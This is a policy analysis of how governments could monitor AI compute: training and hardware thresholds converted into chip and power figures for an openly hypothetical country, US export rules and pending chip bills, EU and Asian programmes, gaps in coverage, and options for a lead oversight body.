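Most governments that want to monitor compute also want more of it, and they often pursue both aims in one document. The 2023 US order included both reporting duties and a section on innovation and competition. The Biden administration's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure paired national security with economic competitiveness.

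The aims conflict when oversight costs companies money, delays construction or requires them to reveal commercial secrets. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, shows how legislators can settle such a conflict. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill's supporters responded to opponents by removing independent audits planned from 2030 and raising the annual revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The higher threshold reduced the number of companies under the bill's strictest rules. The bill also promoted the industry by creating a consortium to build a public computing cluster for research.

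Exports raise a similar problem. CNAS argues that the United States has relied too heavily on restricting chip exports, which risks alienating allies and encouraging rival suppliers. It wants Washington to promote American AI abroad while keeping the most advanced training in the United States and among its closest allies. In 2025, for example, the US government announced a deal that would allow the United Arab Emirates to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Each year's imports would equal half the invented country's stock, and US officials could not inspect the chips at will. CNAS therefore attaches security safeguards to its proposal, but every such sale still adds to the number of chips that someone has to track.

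A plan can handle the conflict between promotion and oversight by setting a separate objective for each, with its own measure, and specifying which takes priority. The invented country could promise a decision on every data centre permit within six months, but refuse a permit to any operator that does not register its chips. Belfield goes further and would let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. This works as long as the company needs something the government controls, such as a permit, a grid connection or an import licence.

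### Low-regret measures and the case for waiting

Drafters must choose objectives before they know how serious the risks are. The Institute for Progress, or IFP, a Washington think tank, addressed this problem in August 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. This is research in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems. In a shorter version, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say that any measure taken now should:

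- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely
- avoid systematically putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies

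Site security does well on this test because model weights are worth protecting from theft whether or not AI research becomes automated. A list of large sites costs little to compile and could also help electricity planners, but it only partly meets the criterion on serious harm, because most work at those sites is harmless. Safety duties need a definition of serious harm, and existing law offers one. Under the law reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Uniform duties can protect cautious companies from rivals that skip safety tests, but duties that apply only above a revenue threshold don't cover small developers that skip them.

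The power to slow development is the hardest to reconcile with the criterion on misuse, since an office that can stop one company's work can favour another's. IFP tries to limit this danger by making the power conditional. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would offer incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, making AI systems safer or preparing society for their effects. Officials monitoring compute would therefore need to know how much of a developer's hardware goes to internal research, which they could not learn from a chip count.

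The case for waiting is that the evidence is still thin and the downsides of acting could be large. IFP itself notes that Anthropic's own tests suggest its recent models are on a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP finds the risks plausible but hard to evaluate, and warns that slower AI development could delay economic growth and cures for diseases. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, particularly because governments might implement it badly. A sceptic could add that new offices seldom close when their original purpose disappears.

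IFP answers that a government with no preparation may respond to the first serious incident with something cruder, such as a broad ban on new data centres. Preparation is also slow. In the nuclear case, DHS took 29 months to write a strategic plan after auditors asked for one, so a government that waits for conclusive evidence may wait years more for a working system. But this argument could justify almost any precaution, however unlikely the danger. It is much stronger for gathering information, which a government can stop with little loss, than for restricting research, because nobody can recover the lost benefits. A plan can therefore start the site list now and require a separate decision, with stated evidence, before anyone uses the list to restrict development.

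### What current thresholds measure

Once a government has chosen its objectives, it needs a rule for which models, machines or companies the plan covers. Training FLOP is the most common unit. In the EU, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026. The Commission's non-binding guidelines set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for classifying models that can generate language or images as general-purpose, according to *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline*, by the international law firm BCLP.

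The US order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. California also uses 10^26. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the state's count includes later fine-tuning, which is extra training to adapt a finished model. An advantage of FLOP is that it measures a particular model, but only the developer, and perhaps its cloud provider, has the records needed to calculate it.

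Cluster speed is a property of the hardware, so officials can know it before anyone trains a model. The US order covered any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second and connections faster than 100 gigabits per second between its machines. Under this definition, officials don't have to guess how efficiently the owner uses the chips. But it leaves out a developer that spreads one training run across several smaller sites. It also doesn't specify a number format, which matters because an H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers long common in training.

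None of these thresholds is in megawatts, but power is the easiest quantity for outsiders to check. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts. In the analysis they rely on, an automated classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. Larger sites are easier to detect because of their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site usually needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of its size, while a one-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket.

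A lower power threshold also covers many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Many of these do no AI work, and smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads above 10 megawatts. A power threshold therefore needs a second condition about AI chips. The term "AI chip" also has to be defined, because a rule limited to specialised processors leaves out gaming cards that can do some of the same work.

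Company size is the simplest unit to verify, since accountants already audit revenue. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most duties in SB 53 fall only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. This spares small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new company could raise billions from investors, train a model well above 10^26 FLOP and earn almost nothing that year.

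### Converting FLOP to chips and megawatts

These units become comparable once drafters assume how long a run lasts and how hard the chips work. Rearranging the formula for the length of a run gives the number of chips:

chips needed = FLOP of the run ÷ (FLOP/s per chip × share of top speed achieved × seconds)

An H100 has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of that speed, each chip would perform about 3.1×10^21 operations in 90 days, so a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 32,000 chips. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, the run would draw about 45 megawatts.

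| Threshold | Source | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | US order, for biology models; EU guidelines, for general-purpose models | 32 | 45 kW |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | US order; California | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | US order, for clusters | 100,000 | 140 MW |

The cluster figure uses top speed, as the order did, and doesn't depend on the length of a run. The other figures change in proportion to the assumptions. Training for 180 days would halve the number of chips needed, as would training with 8-bit numbers at the same share of top speed.

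The table shows that site monitoring cannot enforce every threshold. Thirty-two chips fit in a few server cabinets, so officials have little chance of detecting a 10^23 FLOP biology model from outside and must rely on the developer to report it. The US thresholds were also inconsistent. A cluster of 40,000 H100s could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 72 days but was too small to need reporting as a cluster. The developer would still have had to report the run. But for foreign customers of American cloud providers, the order's interim definition required both 10^26 FLOP and a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s, so it would not have covered the same run by a foreign customer at that site.

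### Choosing coverage in the invented country

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the invented country's million H100s draw 1.4 gigawatts in total. As in most countries, a few sites hold much of the hardware:

| Size of site | Number of sites | Chips per site | Power per site | Time for a 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 3 | 150,000 | 210 MW | 19 days |
| Large | 7 | 40,000 | 56 MW | 72 days |
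| Medium | 20 | 10,000 | 14 MW | 9 to 10 months |
| Small | 30 | about 2,300 | 3.3 MW | over 3 years |

The US cluster threshold would cover three sites and 45 per cent of the chips. A threshold of 45 megawatts would cover ten sites and 73 per cent of the chips, including every site that could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days. A threshold of 10 megawatts would cover 30 sites and 93 per cent. Covering the last 7 per cent would double the number of sites officials have to deal with.

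Whether the small sites matter depends on the objective. They can be left out of a list of sites that could each train a frontier model alone, but together they hold 70,000 chips, too many to ignore in a search for smuggled hardware. Each could also complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about four months, so a country that wanted to enforce the EU's threshold through site records alone would have to cover all 60.

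Two levels of reporting would meet most of these needs. All 60 operators could declare their chips and owners once a year and after any large transfer. The operators of the ten largest sites could also report their main users every month and give notice of planned runs above 10^26 FLOP. A government worried about smuggling would need all operators to report transfers sooner.

Several proposals for international agreements also use two levels, but with much lower thresholds because they aim to prevent the most dangerous systems. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals, four of which give specific figures. The proposed bans on training start at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Three of the four would also monitor or license hardware, starting at 16 H100s in the strictest proposal and about 1,000 in the loosest. Those hardware thresholds would cover far more than 60 sites, and satellites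 could find few of them.

### Does compute predict risk?

All these thresholds are based on the assumption that models trained with more compute are more likely to be dangerous. Critics say this relationship is weak and becoming weaker. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises computer scientist Sara Hooker's 2024 argument that the link between training compute and risk is unstable, and that thresholds don't account for what users can get from a model after training. Ansari adds that developers increasingly improve results at inference by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem, and by connecting it to tools and memory so that it can work as an agent.

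Ansari also cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to build a highly capable model below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand an already trained model, or spend more compute on inference. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses heavy inference. A 90-day training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 320 H100s, and any of the invented country's small sites could complete the same training in under two weeks. Ansari's figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show how much a training threshold could miss if inference could replace that much training compute.

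*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that includes both kinds of compute:

capability score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The weights a and b set how much each kind of compute contributes to the score. If they are equal, a model with a hundredth of the training compute gets the same score when it uses a hundred times as much inference compute. The paper presents the score as an imperfect approximation. It would be difficult to write into law because inference compute depends on how each customer runs the model, whereas training compute is fixed once the final version is complete. A model could cross the legal threshold months after release because a user ran it with more inference compute.

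Defenders of thresholds reply that a first filter only has to pick out models for closer examination, and doesn't have to predict risk well. Belfield adds that scrutiny costs little compared with a frontier training run. EU legislators were similarly modest in recital 111 of the AI Act, where they described training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Ansari accepts thresholds for screening models before release, but denies that they are enough to govern what happens afterwards.

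Testers can examine and clear harmless models above the threshold, but no one examines dangerous models below it, so a plan needs another way to bring those in. Article 51 of the EU AI Act provides one by allowing the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII requires the Commission to consider features besides compute, such as the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data (both provisions are on artificialintelligenceact.eu). Such a power helps only if the government employs people who test models below the threshold, or at least follow what others find.

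The objection matters more for some objectives than others. It is irrelevant to chip diversion, since a smuggled chip is illegal whatever it runs. It is most serious for safety duties that attach to training FLOP. It is less serious for a list of large sites, because chips used for inference also occupy data centres and draw power. But separate copies of a model can answer users from different sites without fast connections between them. A developer could rent all 30 small sites in the invented country and have 70,000 chips for inference without any of those sites appearing on a list of sites above 10 megawatts. To detect this, officials would have to add up each developer's compute across every site it uses, which requires even small operators to name their largest customers.

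## Listing existing programmes and finding the gaps

Most governments already collect some information about compute, usually for other reasons. Customs officers record imported electronics, grid companies know how much power each data centre has contracted for, and planning offices keep drawings of the buildings. Before creating a new reporting duty, drafters should find these records and work out what none of them covers. The US Domestic Nuclear Detection Office (DNDO) started in the same way, and finished its first inventory within about six months.

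### Sorting programmes by stage

An inventory is easier to use if it follows a chip from its designer to a finished model. Six stages cover most of what a government might want to know:

- chip sale, when a designer sells its chips or keeps them for its own use
- shipment, when the chips cross a border or change hands
- site, where an operator installs and powers them
- cloud rental, when a customer uses chips that belong to someone else
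- training run, when a developer uses them to build or improve a model
- model release, when the developer offers the result to others

For each programme, drafters should record who reports, what they report, how often, and to which office. They should also note whether the reporting requirement is in force or only proposed, and whether any official has changed a decision because of the information.

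Drafters can find the gaps by following one objective through the stages. Suppose the invented country's customs office knows that a million AI chips have entered, and its electricity regulator has a list of the 60 data centres and their power. If neither office records serial numbers, they cannot tell which chips are at which site, even though the sale, shipment and site stages all look covered. Suppose also that nobody keeps a list of cloud customers. A shared identifier would link chips to sites without much new law, but a customer list would need a new legal duty.

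### US export licences and the November 2026 rule

US federal rules on compute mostly concern chip exports, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses. Until November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China or another restricted country, wherever it took delivery, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). BIS considers the parties to the sale and the risk that someone will divert the chips to China or use them for advanced AI or military purposes (Mondaq, 2026). The exporter must obtain the licence, but a data centre operator also breaks the law if it knowingly buys chips exported without one.

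A licence records what a buyer may receive, which can differ greatly from what it has. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial for certain exports to China and Macau with case-by-case review. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the H200, the most advanced chip it could sell there. An official who used licences as a registry would have wrongly counted almost as many chips in China as the invented country owns.

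BIS also learned little from export licences about who used the chips after delivery. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips were renting them in third countries. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to align controls on remote access with those on physical shipment. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

The rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) both give the threshold as 12 million total processing performance (TPP). A chip's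 TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is about 2,000 × 8, or 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s.

This is a small amount by the standards of frontier training. Under the earlier assumptions about chips and power, 750 H100s would draw about one megawatt and perform 2.3×10^24 FLOP in 90 days, roughly a fortieth of a 10^26 FLOP run. They would fill a third of one of the invented country's small sites. Satellites cannot reliably find a site that size, let alone identify its customers, so BIS depends on company records.

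The rule creates such records by making suppliers responsible for what they know. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep evidence of a foreign data centre's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if the data centre refuses to provide this information, the law presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The rule counts the capacity of linked data centres together. It can also cover chips already installed if their operator starts using them for a restricted customer. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

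BIS also now requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt, provided that monthly reports are filed. These reports will give BIS regular data on those shipments, but it will have no such data on most rental customers, because suppliers and data centres keep the ownership records until someone applies for a licence or BIS investigates. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers use to suggest products.

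In the same document, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration published in January 2025 but that was never enforced. The rescission removed a scheme for approving trusted data centres in advance and, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, a control on exports of model weights. A government whose objective is site security should record the loss of the weights control in its inventory, even though the loss changed nothing in practice.

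Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and a large customer of Nvidia, shows why an inventory should also record who acts on the information. Lau and colleagues relay a *New York Times* account that Commerce agents spent months investigating the company for suspected chip smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the department passed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List, which names buyers that need special permission, until 23 November 2026. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. About a year passed between the hand-over and the listing, and more complete shipment records would not have shortened that time.

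### Bills before Congress

In early December 2026, three bills on chip exports were close to becoming part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defence bill. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. But as of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it, so an inventory should list all three as pending.

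The AI Overwatch Act concerns chip sales. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January, Commerce would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block them by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Later drafts were stricter, but accounts of them differ. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-generation chips to China, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips and on remote access to them. The published text is needed to determine which is right.

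The Match Act covers an earlier step, the machines that make chips. US officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then apply American controls to foreign toolmakers. Negotiators softened a planned ban on servicing restricted machines already in China, so companies such as ASML would need US permission to service them. The third bill, the Chip Security Act, covers where chips go after export.

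Supporters want these controls in a statute because an administration can reverse its own rules, as BIS did in January when it relaxed its licensing policy. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* says the best argument against them is that excluding Nvidia from China would leave Huawei a protected market in which to improve its chips. That would affect monitoring as well as trade, because the US government has no licensing records for chips that Chinese companies design, make and sell at home.

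The Remote Access Security Act, one of two other proposals that were further from becoming law, has passed the House. It would let Commerce require a licence for remote access to controlled chips if it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Act could apply to a rental agreement itself, whereas the November rule reaches one only through the chips a data centre receives or holds. The timing is urgent for drafters because the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

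The FRONTIER Act would cover developers. Representative Lori Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Under the outline, a company that had spent at least $5 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months would have to let independent experts assess it continually on its premises, with access to its staff and internal models. The company would choose its assessors until enough were licensed for the Commerce Department to assign them. The spending threshold would include a well-funded company with no revenue, which California's $500 million revenue test leaves out, but it would miss any developer that built a dangerous model cheaply.

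### Coverage of the United States by stage

There is much less federal law on compute inside the United States. On 3 December President Trump signed a permitting law that requires new data centres to plan either to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or to build their own supply (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). Regulators could learn a good deal about future sites from these plans, but the law concerns electricity bills, and a power plan does not show which chips a company will install.

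No federal law has required developers to report training runs since the Trump administration revoked the 2023 executive order. State laws on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois partly fill this gap. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. These laws use training compute to define which models they cover, but they do not require an inventory of chips.

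| Stage | In force, December 2026 | Pending in Congress | What federal officials still do not routinely learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sale | Export licences for certain countries and buyers | AI Overwatch Act; Match Act, for chipmaking tools | Who buys chips inside the United States, and how many a designer keeps |
| Shipment | Export licences and the Entity List | Chip Security Act | Where most chips are after delivery |
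| Site | Power plans for new data centres | None of the bills above | The number and type of chips at each US site |
| Cloud rental | The November rule, for customers tied to China and other restricted countries | Remote Access Security Act; AI Overwatch Act | Who most of the other large customers are |
| Training run | State laws only | FRONTIER Act outline | The size and timing of planned runs |
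| Model release | State laws and voluntary federal testing | FRONTIER Act outline | Test results that a developer chooses not to share |

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, but the federal rules in force focus on chip exports. This makes sense if the objective is to stop diversion. If the government also wanted to know who can train frontier models, the largest gap would be in the rules' coverage of domestic compute.

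### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that companies export or move within or between foreign countries. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The most recent full text is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the Michigan congressman offered in June as an addition to the House defence bill. Eastland's sources said the three bills had changed little in the final negotiations, but the details below could still differ from the law.

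In the 2025 text published by the House Select Committee on China, a mechanism was simply any security feature in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one. The June text adds four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer has permission to keep the chips
- periodic statements that all chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that keeps continuous control of them, or from another organisation that Commerce considers reliable
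- location checks in which a chip exchanges signals with a trusted server at a known place, using secure software or firmware
- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. In the invented country, it might accept statements from an American cloud provider that runs one of the three largest sites, but require audits or signal-based checks at a small site run by an unfamiliar reseller. It could not require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's performance, such as a remote off switch, or demand physical changes to the hardware for location checks. The section would not apply to chips inside the United States.

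If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the June text would set these dates:

| Step | Time after enactment | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes draft regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, and exported chips must have a mechanism | 1 year | End of 2027 |
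| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | End of 2028 |
| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms recommended in that assessment | Up to 2 years after the assessment | End of 2030 |

These deadlines are upper limits, and Commerce could act sooner. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the original 2025 version allowed 180 days for the first mechanisms instead of a year. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, also objects that the bill describes inspections as "periodic", when inspectors need to arrive at random or with little warning. This criticism of the wording is sound, but Commerce could still require unannounced visits in its regulations.

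The June text also changes the reporting requirement. The March text that Rehman quotes required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be. Under the June text, the rule "may include" such a duty. Without it, a company could run the checks and not report the failures. The June text also allows, but does not require, Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Rehman would make this record compulsory. It would be the nearest thing in US law to a compute registry, though it would cover only chips abroad, and the governments of the countries where those chips are would have no right to see it.

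Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. A waiver is therefore most likely when foreign chips are plentiful and American export records cover a shrinking share of the world's compute. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice of a waiver and a quantitative analysis.

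Nvidia and other members of an industry group had objected that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. Eastland reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show US government auditors where Nvidia's processors are.

This announcement weakens the objection but does not settle it. Nvidia would be unlikely to impose software on customers if it thought the task impossible. However, announcing the software does not show that it works, and only a year earlier Barnett and colleagues had found no working prototypes of location verification built into chips. The requirement also applies only to those cloud companies, and government auditors would be relying on a tool written by the company whose sales they are checking. The bill can work without the software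 because inspectors can count chips using standard warehouse methods. For audits, the open question is how many inspectors Commerce can hire.

### The European Union, the United Kingdom, China and South Korea

Outside the United States, governments have mostly made rules for models, and the EU's are the most detailed. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. Since developers allocate compute in advance, they often know before training ends that a model will reach the threshold. The Commission gained powers to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

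The EU also collects data on sites through the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, which was not designed for AI. It requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy performance every year. A building with 500 H100s would exceed that threshold, so the directive covers far smaller sites than satellites can find. But the reports do not count AI chips, and neither law requires officials to match the sites in one database with the developers in the other. An EU drafter might gain more from linking the two databases than from creating a new reporting scheme.

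| Jurisdiction | Hardware and sites | Training runs and models | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yearly energy reports from sites of 500 kW or more | Notice at 10^25 FLOP, with powers to investigate and fine | A count of AI chips |
| UK | A bill introduced in November 2025 with security duties for data centres, generally from 1 MW | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute | Any duty to report a training run |
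| China | A 2023 plan with a national target for total computing capacity | Security assessments and algorithm filings for certain public services | Models that a company uses only internally |
| South Korea | Public support for AI data centres | Risk assessment and mitigation duties for models, starting from 10^26 FLOP | A record of who uses which site |

China's 2023 plan aimed for more than 300 exaFLOP/s (3×10^20 operations per second) of national capacity by 2025. Ministries have to count capacity to judge such a target, so a plan to expand compute can also produce data a regulator could use. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exclude models that organisations develop and use without offering them publicly. South Korea's duties come from its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, and its implementing decree.

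Malaysia may soon have one of the more useful data sets. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose both their AI chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A regulator with both figures could notice a site whose power use did not match its declared chips.

### Five gaps that remain

Overseas sites are the first of five gaps in most of these programmes. A government has no right to inspect a data centre in another country, yet its own companies may train models there. The United States can attach conditions to chips it exports, and the Commerce Department has been doing so more widely since November. Most countries do not make advanced AI chips, so they cannot do the same. They would need an agreement with the host country or a rule requiring their own developers to report compute wherever they use it.

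Rented compute is harder for governments to track than owned compute because usually only the operator knows who the customer is. The November rule creates checks on customers from one group of countries. If a plan has the broader aim of identifying who can train frontier models, the government would need the names of large customers of any nationality.

A third gap is the use of models inside the company that built them. Laws that apply only after release don't cover the months a developer may spend using a new model for its own research. California's SB 53 is an exception, because it requires large developers to give the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This gap could involve a lot of hardware, since Epoch AI estimates that research and development took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

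Governments also own compute, in national laboratories, armed forces and intelligence agencies. The EU directive exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection, and the main US proposals target private companies and exports. There are good reasons to keep military capacity out of a public register, but if the lead body doesn't know the figure either, its national total will be wrong by an unknown amount, and it may mistake a government site for an undeclared private one. Recording this capacity in a classified annex would solve both problems.

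The fifth gap concerns chips that Nvidia does not make. The export rules and the Chip Security Act classify chips by performance and purpose, so they include AMD's, but Nvidia's tracking software covers only Nvidia's products. Some chips never go through an ordinary sale. The TPUs that Google designs and keeps, for example, make up nearly a fifth of the world's AI compute, based on Epoch AI's figures. A registry built on sales invoices would miss these chips, so it would have to record them when they arrive at a data centre.

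Drafters still have to rank the gaps. DNDO identified gaps in nuclear detection but never turned them into an agreed order of spending. The invented country has no chip designers and 60 domestic sites. If its main objective is to list who can train frontier models, it should begin with rented compute, because a single law requiring operators to name large customers would show who uses the million chips in the country. Overseas sites would come next. If the government wanted to enforce safety duties before release, internal use would come first.

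### Scoring the compute provisions of the 2025 AI Action Plan

The United States has one government-wide document that discusses chips, data centres and models together. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, with more than 90 recommended actions. Mondaq describes it as a strategy of offensive and defensive policies for winning the global AI race. It was not written as an oversight plan, and most of its compute provisions concern faster permits, more electricity and more American chip manufacturing. The few that concern control call for exploring location verification, closer work between Commerce and the intelligence agencies on chip smuggling, and secure data centres for military and intelligence use.

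The scores below apply GAO's three ratings to the five parts of a national compute plan. They are illustrative judgements, and GAO has not issued them.

| Part of a plan | What the compute provisions contain | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Clear aims, such as keeping advanced chips out of countries of concern, but no targets or dates | Partially addresses |
| Roles | Named agencies for most actions, but no body answerable for compute as a whole | Partially addresses |
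| Funding | No cost estimates for the monitoring and enforcement work | Does not address |
| Data use | Information on diversion should guide where officials check how buyers use chips, but the plan sets no rules on access or protection | Partially addresses |
| Programme monitoring | No milestones, measures or scheduled review | Does not address |

The ratings for roles and data use are open to dispute. Roles could get the top rating, because the document names Commerce, the White House science office and the National Security Council for the work on location verification. The document gives data use little more than a sentence, which could justify the lowest rating. The ratings for funding and programme monitoring are harder to dispute, and GAO found the same two parts missing from DNDO's first strategic plan in 2010.

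The rating does not capture another weakness in how the plan treats its objectives. The plan calls for exporting American AI to allies and denying advanced compute to rivals, but it does not set which takes priority when sales and security conflict. In December 2025, five months after the plan was published, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Officials could cite the plan to defend that decision as a way of keeping foreign buyers on American technology, and critics could cite it to attack the decision as a failure to deny compute to a rival.

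A low score here is not evidence that the plan failed to achieve its own aims. Some of its ideas on compute have moved forward, with location checks now in the Chip Security Act and an export promotion programme already running. An auditor judging the plan by those aims would look at how many data centres received permits, how long the permits took, and how much American hardware went to allies.

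## Choosing a lead body and dividing the work

The 2025 AI Action Plan named an agency for most of its compute tasks but made nobody answerable for compute as a whole. A national compute plan fills that gap by naming a lead body. A single case may involve customs records, electricity data, a cloud provider's customer list and a developer's legal duties, and no existing agency is likely to handle all of these. The lead body does not have to do all the work itself, but it must know whether others have done theirs and be able to act if they haven't.

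### Six options

The ratings below are working judgements on five criteria. Secrets include both classified intelligence and companies' confidential data.

| Lead body | Legal authority | Technical skill | Access to secrets | Independence from industry | Speed of set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control agency | Strong over exports, weak at home | Good on chips, weaker on models | Good | Fair, though its ministry may also promote exports | Already exists |
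| Technical institute | Usually none | Strong | Depends on agreements with companies | Fair, but it needs their cooperation | Months |
| Intelligence or security office | Often limited at home | Varies | Best | Good | Already exists |
| New regulator | As strong as its law | Has to hire | As its law allows | Good if it has its own funding | Years |
| Industry-funded self-regulator | Comes from the agency above it | Strong | Weak on classified material | Poor without close supervision | Months if voluntary, years if compulsory |
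| Interagency council | None of its own | Borrowed from members | Good | Depends on who advises it | Days or weeks |

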